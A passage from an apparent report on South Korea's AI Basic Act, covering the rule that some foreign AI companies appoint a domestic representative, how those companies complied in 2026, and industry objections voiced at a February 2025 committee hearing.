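Some foreign AI companies must appoint a domestic representative under Article 36, an agent in South Korea who answers to the government for them. The rule applies to AI companies without an address or place of business in the country. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, lists the thresholds in Article 29 of the enforcement decree. Meeting any one of them is enough:

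- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea during the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine for disobeying an order under the Act

The representative submits reports on the safety of the most advanced AI systems, asks the ministry whether a system is high-impact, and helps the company meet its duties for high-impact AI, including by checking that its documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the foreign company is responsible.

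The Act allows a fine of up to 30 million won for not appointing anyone, but the decree sets it at 20 million won, whether it is the company's first violation or its third. 이 sees this as strict because there is no lighter penalty for a first offence. But the fine also doesn't rise for repeat violations, and it is only 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that makes 1 trillion won a year.

Compliance was poor in the first months. In August 2026 only Anthropic had both appointed and registered a representative, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026). Google had applied and was correcting its paperwork, and OpenAI hadn't finished registering. The ministry said a company with a Korean subsidiary may still need a representative if its foreign headquarters runs the service. People in the industry thought some companies saw no urgency because they were already talking to the government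 regularly.

Jo In-cheol, whose own bill was among the 19, proposed stricter rules in May 2026. Companies would have to report any change of representative, give preference to a Korean subsidiary for the role and keep a contact person reachable at all times.

### Industry's objections in February 2025

The Korea Internet Corporations Association, a business group, doubted that the Act would promote industry. Its research institute published a paper entitled "Promotion Laws That Block Industry" on 31 December 2024, five days after the plenary vote, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*.

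The association's chairman, Park Seong-ho, took the complaint to the Science and ICT committee at its hearing on 25 February 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* quotes him and other witnesses at length but includes nothing from Lee. Park Seong-ho wanted the promotion provisions to take effect first, with a grace period of two or three years for the regulatory ones. He thought "high-impact" would be hard to define and asked for the enforcement decree to include exemptions from the labelling duty. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, also found terms such as "significant impact" uncertain.

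Critics also objected to the investigation power in Article 40, fearing that companies would file false complaints to have officials inspect a competitor's records. The ministry had said it would use the power as little as possible, and Park Seong-ho asked the committee to make sure it did.

Besides complaining about the Act, participants at the hearing called for more open public data, including court judgments, which Lee had wanted since at least the previous year. The ministry later promised to hold back on investigations and fines, which gave the companies part of the delay they had asked for.
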